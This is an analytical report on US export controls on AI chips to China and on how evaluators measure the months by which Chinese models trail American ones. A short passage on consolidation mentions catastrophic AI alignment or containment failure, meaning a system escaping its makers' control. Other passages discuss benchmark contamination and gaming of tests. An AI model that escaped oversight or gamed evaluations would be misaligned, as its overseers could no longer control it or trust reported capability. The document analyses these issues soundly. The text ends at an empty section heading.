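# How closely Chinese AI labs tracked the US frontier under export controls, 2023 to 2026

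## What were Chinese AI labs cut off from, and when?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China. Chinese companies have still released AI models that match American ones, some months after the American ones came out. The lag is the time between the date an American model first reached a level of capability and the date a Chinese model reached it. Interpreting the lag requires knowing what chips Chinese developers could buy at each point, and that changed repeatedly. In four years, Washington banned Nvidia's best chips, then banned the versions Nvidia had redesigned for China, then allowed one redesign back in and approved a much stronger chip. Beijing then held up most of the deliveries.

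### Models, training and chips

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to continue a text. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given date, counting only those released to the public unless stated otherwise. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A *closed* model is available only through its developer's service. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and most of the best American ones are closed.

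*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run models. They measure a training run's compute in operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A run of 10^25 operations is now ordinary for a leading lab. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so one H100 would need more than 300 years for such a run. Ten thousand could finish it in about twelve days at peak speed, but in practice they take a good deal longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

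Nearly all of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result at the same time. An AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units for doing this, while a laptop processor has a few fast, versatile cores, so training a frontier model on ordinary processors is impractical. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

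US regulators rate a chip's arithmetic by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's TPP is about 15,800. A chip's usefulness also depends on its interconnect and memory. No single chip can train a frontier model, so engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results many times a second. Interconnect speed, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s), is the rate of that exchange, and when it is low, chips sit idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that it can read parameters quickly. Fast memory matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip reads through the parameters again for each word it writes. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be poor for training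 but quite good for running finished models for customers.

### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and is run by the fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its V3 and R1 models, released around the start of 2025, first made it widely known abroad how close Chinese models were to the US frontier. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which it has published in many sizes. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which called itself Zhipu AI until 2025, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that US suppliers need a license to serve. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, builds models for text, speech and video. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models and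 keeps most of its best work closed. It is far richer than any of the start-ups.

### From the first ban to the memory rule, 2022 to 2024

The cut-off began on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, for any further sale of its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also received a notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the general rule on October 7, and the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, published it on October 13.

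In 2022, BIS restricted advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the tools Chinese factories would need to make the chips. It also limited the help Americans could give those factories. The controls covered certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology, because otherwise a chip made in Taiwan might have escaped them. BIS restated its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said that China's government wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the American military, and that AI could speed the design of weapons and surveillance systems. When a commenter asked for a longer delay before such rules took effect, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts.

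The rule required a license only for chips with both high processing performance and an interconnect of 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia soon avoided the requirement by keeping the processing performance and slowing the interconnect. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, gives 400 GB/s for the resulting A800 and 300 GB/s for the H800, though DeepSeek's engineers, who trained on the H800, put it at 400 GB/s. For about a year, Chinese labs could lawfully buy chips that calculated as fast as the banned ones but exchanged data more slowly.

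Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to join the US restrictions on chipmaking. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment followed in July, and the Dutch license requirement in September (Caixin Global, 2025). On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a new chip rule that dropped the interconnect test (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). From then on, a chip needed a license if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on "performance density", which is performance relative to the area of the chip. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips, each under the threshold, into one strong system.

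Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products the rule covered, along with the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The official text set November 17 as the effective date (the press release had said November 16), but the government told Nvidia in late October that the rule applied to it immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

In October 2023, BIS also applied the license requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buying subsidiary was located. It reviewed applications from these companies under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. It asked for public comments on cloud providers that rent out chips by the hour, but did not change the rules on such rentals for the next three years.

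Nvidia designed a new chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, roughly 15 percent of the H100's, but it has fast memory, so it suited companies that wanted to run models for customers. Chinese firms bought it in large numbers through 2024 and into 2025. In December 2023, according to CSIS, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told a defense forum that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would "control it the very next day", but her department left the H20 on sale.

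On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* and extended its controls to more chipmaking tools that foreign firms build with American technology. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions for their toolmakers and were expected to announce matching controls in return. The memory rule targeted Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei, more than the AI labs, because even a firm that can make a decent processor cannot sell a competitive AI chip without fast memory. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics.

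### Two years of reversals

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to limit Chinese access to advanced chips through third countries. BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 13, 2025, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The framework sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and introduced the first control on model weights, covering those of certain advanced closed models. China was already in the bottom tier in practice, so the framework would have affected Chinese labs indirectly, by making it harder to obtain chips, or data centers full of them, in other countries. Companies were to comply from May 15. On May 13, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues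 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The withdrawal left lawyers unsure which older provisions were still in force, because the framework had restated several of them. BIS took another year to resolve one of the larger questions, confirming on May 31, 2026 that the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

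By then the same administration had tightened the rules on the H20, telling Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the chip needed a license. Nvidia (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice. In July the company said that Washington would grant licenses, and in August it did. Nvidia later stated in its annual report that it made about $60 million in sales under those licenses, little more than one percent of its H20 sales in the weeks before the April notice.

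Part of the reason was that Beijing no longer wanted its companies to buy. According to Energy Daily's chronology of the dispute, soon after Nvidia's July announcement China reportedly barred its firms from ordering the H20 and pushed them toward domestic chips. That September Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that American curbs and Chinese policy would together help China's chip industry grow, and said it was "nanoseconds behind us". Nvidia had billions in sales at stake, so he may have understated the gap. From mid-2025 onward, a Chinese lab that wanted an Nvidia chip needed approval from both Washington and Beijing.

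President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, and said he would allow sales of the H200. This is a different class of chip from the H20. It has the H100's arithmetic, more than six times the H20's, and faster memory than either, although Nvidia had newer generations on sale to Americans by then. BIS wrote the decision into law in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and it attached a list of conditions:

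- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely.

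BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Exporters also had to bring the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff before sending them to China.

Washington approved around ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips shipped for months. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August, Chinese regulators let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under Chinese import licenses. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), and Beijing required most of those chips to stay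 outside the mainland.

Licensed shipments to China had stopped again by November 17, 2026, when Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family there in the quarter to October 25. She gave no reason for the halt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. One figure probably includes something the other leaves out.

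### Renting what they could not buy

Throughout this period, Chinese labs could use chips that could not be exported to China by renting access to them abroad. BIS had concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that giving a customer computing capacity over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore rent an American chip in a data center in Malaysia, for example. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving customers remote access to hardware that could not be shipped to them.

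BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to stop anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions, according to the press release from BIS (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP, counted across linked sites. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model in reasonable time but enough for a good deal of smaller work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the other provisions. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain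 a license. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, with an exclusion for American companies operating there. BIS also formally removed most of the diffusion framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

The table lists the turning points against the strongest Nvidia AI chip that a lab in mainland China could lawfully buy after each.

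| Date | Decision | Strongest Nvidia AI chip on lawful sale |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 and October 7, 2022 | License for A100 and H100; general rule | A800, then H800 |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS drops the interconnect test | H20, once Nvidia had designed it |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | H20 |
| January 13 to May 13, 2025 | Diffusion framework, then its withdrawal | H20 until April 9 |
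| April 9, 2025 | License for the H20 | Chips weaker than the H20 |
| August 2025 | First H20 licenses | H20, against Beijing's wishes |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with approval from both capitals |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia discloses that H200 shipments have stopped | No H200s arriving from Nvidia |
| November 19, 2026 | License for large-scale rental abroad | No change |

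Even at its strictest, the cut-off was partial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what remained open: some advanced chips under license, some equipment and tools, computing power from third parties, older manufacturing technology, open-source software and joint research, and training for Chinese staff. Labs also kept the chips they had bought before each ban, and smugglers and Huawei supplied others. The years from 2022 to 2026 are a poor test of export controls because the restrictions kept changing. Their target shifted from fast interconnects to processing speed, memory and then rented computing time, and their severity rose and fell. From mid-2025, the Chinese government was also blocking some of the same purchases for its own reasons. A model released in early 2025 could have been trained on H800s that its developer bought legally in 2023, so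 comparisons of the lag behind US labs before and after a given rule also need to account for the delay between buying chips and releasing a model.

### Why the size of the lag matters

Much of the interest in the lag comes from a proposal called consolidation, under which the United States, alone or with its allies, would bring frontier AI development into one or a few supervised projects. Supporters argue partly that this would mean fewer and less hurried critical attempts. A critical attempt is the first time someone builds or runs an AI system that could cause a catastrophe if its alignment failed (it pursued goals its makers did not intend) or its containment failed (it got out of their control). Five competing companies might make five such attempts in a year, each hurrying because of the others, while one project might make a single attempt and take its time. But a Chinese rival outside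 the project will still make its own. If that rival is two years behind, the project has two years in which to go slowly and perhaps learn something that makes the rival's attempt safer. If it is three months behind, consolidation still removes some American attempts, but the Chinese attempt follows three months later and the pressure to hurry remains.

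## How do you measure a lag in months?

Nobody can observe the lag directly. Evaluators see only test scores, and they turn scores into months in four steps:

1. They test many models, American and Chinese, and combine each model's results into one number, a *capability index*.
2. They plot the American models by release date and keep only those that beat every American model before them. Joined up, these record-setters form a line that climbs over time, the US frontier.
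3. They take a Chinese model's score and look up when that line first reached the same height.
4. They count the months from that date to the Chinese model's release.

Anyone can calculate the lag by hand from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes. The index's scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, scores 149.2. The first American model to score at least that high was GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, so the lag is eight and a half months.

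That result is sensitive to small differences in score. Four days before V4 Pro, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0, just above GPT-5 and its stronger version GPT-5 Pro (150.3). The first American model to match K2.6 is therefore Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, which gives K2.6 a lag of five months. The two Chinese models' scores are less than two points apart, well within the margin of error, but their lags differ by three and a half months.

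The US frontier stays flat between record-setting releases and then jumps, so a Chinese model that scores just above a US record appears much closer to the frontier than one that scores just below it. Fitting a straight line through the record-setters reduces this distortion. Epoch's line passed V4 Pro's level in mid-July 2025 and K2.6's at the end of August, which makes their lags 9.2 and 7.6 months. Uncertainty in the scores also makes a lag quoted to the month less exact than it looks. V4 Pro's 90 percent interval, from 147.5 to 151.2, corresponds to a lag of 5 to 10.5 months on the stepped frontier and 7.5 to 11 months on the fitted line.

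The method also works only in retrospect, because it dates levels that some Chinese model has already reached. When V4 Pro came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been available for one day and scored 158.7. The data could not show how long a Chinese developer would need to match it, and by mid-August no Chinese model in Epoch's table had done so. Averaging only the completed catch-ups will miss a lead that is still growing.

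### Putting many tests on one scale

A plain average of test results makes a poor index, because models often take different tests, some harder than others. Scoring 70 percent in school arithmetic is a smaller achievement than scoring 70 percent in research physics. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare students who took different exams, and they solve it with *item response theory*. It estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

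The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, uses the simplest version of the theory. CAISI (2026) assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and supposes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As capability rises above difficulty, its probability of success climbs toward 1, quickly at first and then slowly. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the table of successes and failures.

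The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI set its scale so that a 200-point difference triples the odds.

CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3). The difference in success rates depends on the task. When GPT-5.5 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about a 7 percent chance. When GPT-5.5's chance is 90 percent, V4 Pro's is about 42 percent, and when it is 99 percent, V4 Pro's is about 89 percent.

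The percentages that developers advertise rarely look that lopsided, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models usually solve with tasks that both usually fail. In an invented example, half of a benchmark's tasks are easy (GPT-5.5 solves 98 percent of them and V4 Pro 81 percent) and half are hard (27 percent and 3 percent). GPT-5.5's odds of solving each task are 12.5 times V4 Pro's, but the total scores are 63 and 42 percent, which makes the odds look only about 2.3 times apart.

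Epoch's index rests on the same theory, but it uses results from whole benchmarks where CAISI uses single tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The technique comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly linearly with capability. Because the index uses whole benchmarks, Epoch needs only published totals, and it can compare two models that never took the same tests as long as results from other models link those tests. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

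Both indices treat capability as one quantity. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at unfamiliar puzzles does not fit that assumption, so its score depends on how much of each the evaluator included.

### Two months or eight?

By DeepSeek's own test results, for example, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are the scores behind the disagreement, except those from a hacking test on which V4 Pro also trailed badly.

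| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (translating software between programming languages) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
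| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the public tests, V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 and beats Opus 4.6 on four of the six. On the two held-out tests, whose questions developers cannot simply download and train on, it is 33 or 34 points behind GPT-5.5. Some of the closeness on the public tests comes from saturation. When three models all score above 90 percent on competition mathematics, the test can show little of any real difference in their ability.

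CAISI's estimate of the lag also depends on how it weights the tests. It gives five subject areas equal weight and divides each area's weight equally among its tests. On the nine tests in its results table, ARC-AGI-2 therefore carries a fifth of the weight, because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, while each of the three mathematics contests carries a fifteenth. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test) make up half the total. If all nine tests counted equally, those three would make up a third, and V4 Pro would presumably look somewhat closer to the frontier. CAISI's weighting is defensible, since three mathematics contests that nearly every model passes provide little information.

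CAISI, the US government office that produced the figure, states that it committed to its test suite beforehand and did not select tests based on results. This matters because a US office assessing a Chinese competitor could be suspected of picking tests V4 Pro would fail. CAISI could also have run the model badly, which happens easily with a new open-weight model on unfamiliar hardware. It ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This rules out a gross error but is weaker evidence that the long software tasks ran properly. In those tasks, the model works through many steps inside the built-in agent program of Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and can go wrong in ways a question-and-answer test would not reveal.

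Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, although CAISI says it will publish a description. CAISI's trend chart uses 16 benchmarks but its table covers only nine, so readers cannot recalculate the 800 points from the published percentages. ARC-AGI-2's held-out questions are only "semi-private", meaning some third parties may have seen them.

Epoch's index is the best independent check on these estimates, although it shares some public tests with CAISI's evaluation. Epoch, which has no government mandate, scores V4 Pro less than a point below GPT-5, the model CAISI also found closest to it. DeepSeek's two-month estimate now looks like the outlier. CAISI's eight-month estimate applies only to V4 Pro. Epoch scored both Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 slightly higher that April, so China's best model may have been somewhat closer to the US frontier than V4 Pro was.

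CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. The US frontier took about eight months to rise the 460 points from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, or about 57 points a month, so the margin is equivalent to about two weeks. But using DeepSeek's tests instead of CAISI's changes the estimated lag by six months.

### Public tests, private tests and old tests

The pattern extends beyond V4 Pro. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Instead of using an index, the analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when a closed model and then an open one first crossed each. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so every threshold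 that o1-preview was first to cross, and that R1 was the first open model to cross, counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The results are based on about 110 such crossings.

The natural explanation for the difference is that public questions leak into training data, or that developers train models on very similar ones. Developers outside China have the same incentive, but the gap between public and private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models benefit more. However, all three reasoning benchmarks in the set are private, and open models lag further in reasoning than in other subjects, so part of the difference may come from the subject tested rather than from keeping the questions private.

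Private tests have biases too, and several of them lengthen the measured lag. To keep questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, but those companies sometimes serve a slightly broken copy of the model. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to OpenAI or Anthropic, while testers can run an open-weight model on their own premises. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Leaks like these would make the American models look better earlier. The true lag probably lies between the public and private results, but closer to the private one, because customers' work, like held-out questions, is new to the model, and because companies with more paying customers have more varied material to learn from.

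Benchmarks also become outdated, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues. Each is designed to separate the models of its day, but developers work on it until everyone scores near the top, and it no longer helps evaluators compare models. The article therefore does not draw one line through all the years since 2022. It divides the period into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras (the last meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools), uses separate tests for each, and sets the best result in each era to 100.

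By that measure, open models catch up with the first leading closed model of each era in about half the time they took in the previous era. In the reasoning era it took eight and a half months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, after 4.8 months. The division into eras makes sense, but the result now depends on which closed model the count starts from. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.5 a score of 150.0, the same as GPT-5, which was released three and a half months earlier. If the count starts from GPT-5, K2.6 took 8.4 months to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues would reply that their tests measure agentic work, which Epoch's broader mix does not isolate. They concede that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, and that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

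### When the index itself changes

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, revised its widely quoted Intelligence Index, and within days a Chinese model looked much weaker although it had not changed. Just before the revision, the company's profile *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed Moonshot's newest model fourth among 215 models with 55 points, three behind the leader.

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index. K3.1 Pro had 46 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58, so the gap had grown from 3 points to 12. At least six models ranked above K3.1 Pro. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. If K3.1 Pro's score had not changed, it was then 19 points behind.

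So the new tests account for nine of the 16 additional points, and the new rival for the other seven. Only the nine are relevant to K3.1 Pro's lag. A stronger American model that arrives later changes neither K3.1 Pro's release date nor the date an American model first reached its level. It lowers K3.1 Pro's rank, widens the gap in points, and sets a new starting date for measuring the next Chinese release's lag. New tests can lengthen K3.1 Pro's own lag by moving it below American models it used to match, so that its nearest American equivalent is an older model.

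The revision replaced three of the older tests with two new ones and swapped three others for harder or cleaned-up versions. Tests with private questions or answers now carry 60 percent of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already shifted weight toward held-out tests in September "to prevent gaming". The detailed scores do not give much support to the idea that the new version exposed Moonshot training to the test. K3.1 Pro trails most on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions (37 percent against 68 for Opus 5.5), and on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks on a computer (34 percent against 59). These tests have weights of 10 and 15 percent and account for nearly seven of the 12 points between the models. Judging by the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, neither is private. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test, K3.1 Pro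 had the highest score of any model, 67 percent.

The difficulty of the tests explains more of the drop than their secrecy does. The revision added tests on which even the leading models fail at least a third of the time. Models' scores differ more on hard tests than on nearly solved ones, such as the mathematics contests in CAISI's table, where the scores were close together.

None of this can be converted into months until someone runs last year's American models on the new tests to find out when one of them first scored 46. On the same day, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale, which a lag calculation needs.

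*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the distances between models' benchmark scores can change substantially while their ranking stays nearly the same. The paper builds a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training, the ranking of models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998. But the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline decline of 0.73. This favors measuring lags by rank, for example by the date on which an American model first beat a given Chinese model, because a gap in points or a lag read from a fitted trend line also requires accurate distances between scores.

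### Why percentages do not convert

Some of the most quoted figures are percentages. Stanford has put the American lead at 2.7 percent, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent and later at 3. A small percentage doesn't necessarily mean the gap has nearly closed, because the zero of an index scale is arbitrary and a percentage of the score therefore has no fixed meaning. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on its then-current index, so three indices compare the same two models.

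| Index | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 149.2 | 158.7 | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | 44 | 55 | 20% |
| CAISI | 800 | 1,260 | 37% |

Epoch and CAISI agree that V4 Pro is about eight months behind, but their percentage gaps differ sixfold. CAISI's scale has an arbitrary zero point, because its formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a task's difficulty. Adding 1,000 points to every model and task would not change its predictions, but the same gap would then be 20 percent. Artificial Analysis's scale is less arbitrary because most of its components are shares of tasks solved. However, 15 percent of its current index is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, which the company converts into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

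Even on a single scale, converting a gap in points to months requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. On Epoch's scale, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability had improved by about 6 points a year. A four-point gap is a lag of about three and a half months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one, so a Chinese developer's lag in months could halve while its gap in points stayed the same.

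Percentages of tasks solved are misleading in the other direction because they have a ceiling. As both countries' models approach 100 percent, the gap between their scores shrinks even if the lag in months does not. On the PUMaC mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score 96 percent, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek has caught up with OpenAI.

### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

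Many of these comparisons, including the 17-benchmark analysis and the one by Cloutier and colleagues, are between open and closed models. That often amounts to comparing China with the United States, but American companies publish open-weight models too. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the best open model of its time. Rerunning the 17-benchmark analysis with only Chinese models gives nearly the same lag after that date but a clearly longer one before it, so open models were close behind up to mid-2024 largely because of Meta.

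The stand-in fails on the Chinese side as well. The October profile of K3.1 Pro labels it proprietary because Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Days later, Artificial Analysis counted it as open-weight when it announced version 5, but noted that the weights were not yet out. Without K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at 32 points, and the gap was 26 points instead of 12. The larger gap was the right one that day for someone who wanted to download a model, and the smaller one for someone who wanted to know what Chinese engineers can build.

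ByteDance is a larger omission. Its best models are mostly closed, so comparisons of open models leave them out, and Epoch AI's table of scores through mid-August 2026 includes no ByteDance model either. If ByteDance's best model were ahead of Moonshot's, neither measure would show it.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every lag so far compares release dates, but developers finish training models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that its training ended in mid-February 2026. The lag between the ends of training equals the lag between releases, plus the American developer's delay, minus the Chinese developer's. If an American developer held a model back for 114 days and a Chinese one for a month, an eight-month lag between releases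 would mean a lag of nearly eleven months between the ends of training.

The delay on the Chinese side is mostly unknown. Cloutier and colleagues mention the view that Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai, which would make the published lag too short. If a Chinese company kept its best model for its own use, the published lag would be too long, and outsiders couldn't tell.

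Release can also be ambiguous. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its index with 60 points but noted that it was unavailable at the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model customers could use, had 56. The best open-weight models, V4 Pro and MiniMax's M3, had 44, so they were 16 points behind if a model that customers could no longer use still counted as the frontier, and 12 points behind if it didn't.

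Release dates are the right choice for comparing products but not for critical attempts, because a dangerous model could cause harm from the day its developer first runs it, which may be months before anyone outside the lab can test it.

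## How far behind were Chinese models from 2023 to 2026?

Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI comparison with data to December 2025. Every model to set a record on Epoch AI's capability index in that time has been American. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest at the start, when no Chinese lab could match GPT-4, and fell steeply during 2024. It roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 and has been shrinking again since.

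### Fourteen months to match GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It scores 126 on Epoch's index, and Chinese models at the time scored much lower. The start-up Baichuan published a small model in June that scores 86. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, from September, scores 112. Yi-34B, which the start-up 01.AI released in November, scores 117, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model that OpenAI sold alongside GPT-4.

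DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 on May 7, 2024, almost 14 months after GPT-4's release. It scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8, and Epoch counts scores within a point of each other as equal. The 90 percent interval on V2's score runs from 118 to 128, so the date is uncertain, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B reached nearly the same score a month later.

There is no measured lag for 2023. Epoch left the earliest record-holder in each country out of its calculation because those models were probably not at the true frontier. For the United States that was Meta's LLaMA-65B, so GPT-4's is the lowest American score left for a Chinese model to match. The seven-month average therefore seems to describe the period from May 2024 onward. Treating it as an average for all the years since 2023 makes Chinese labs look closer to the frontier in 2023 than they were.

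### The lag falls to four months

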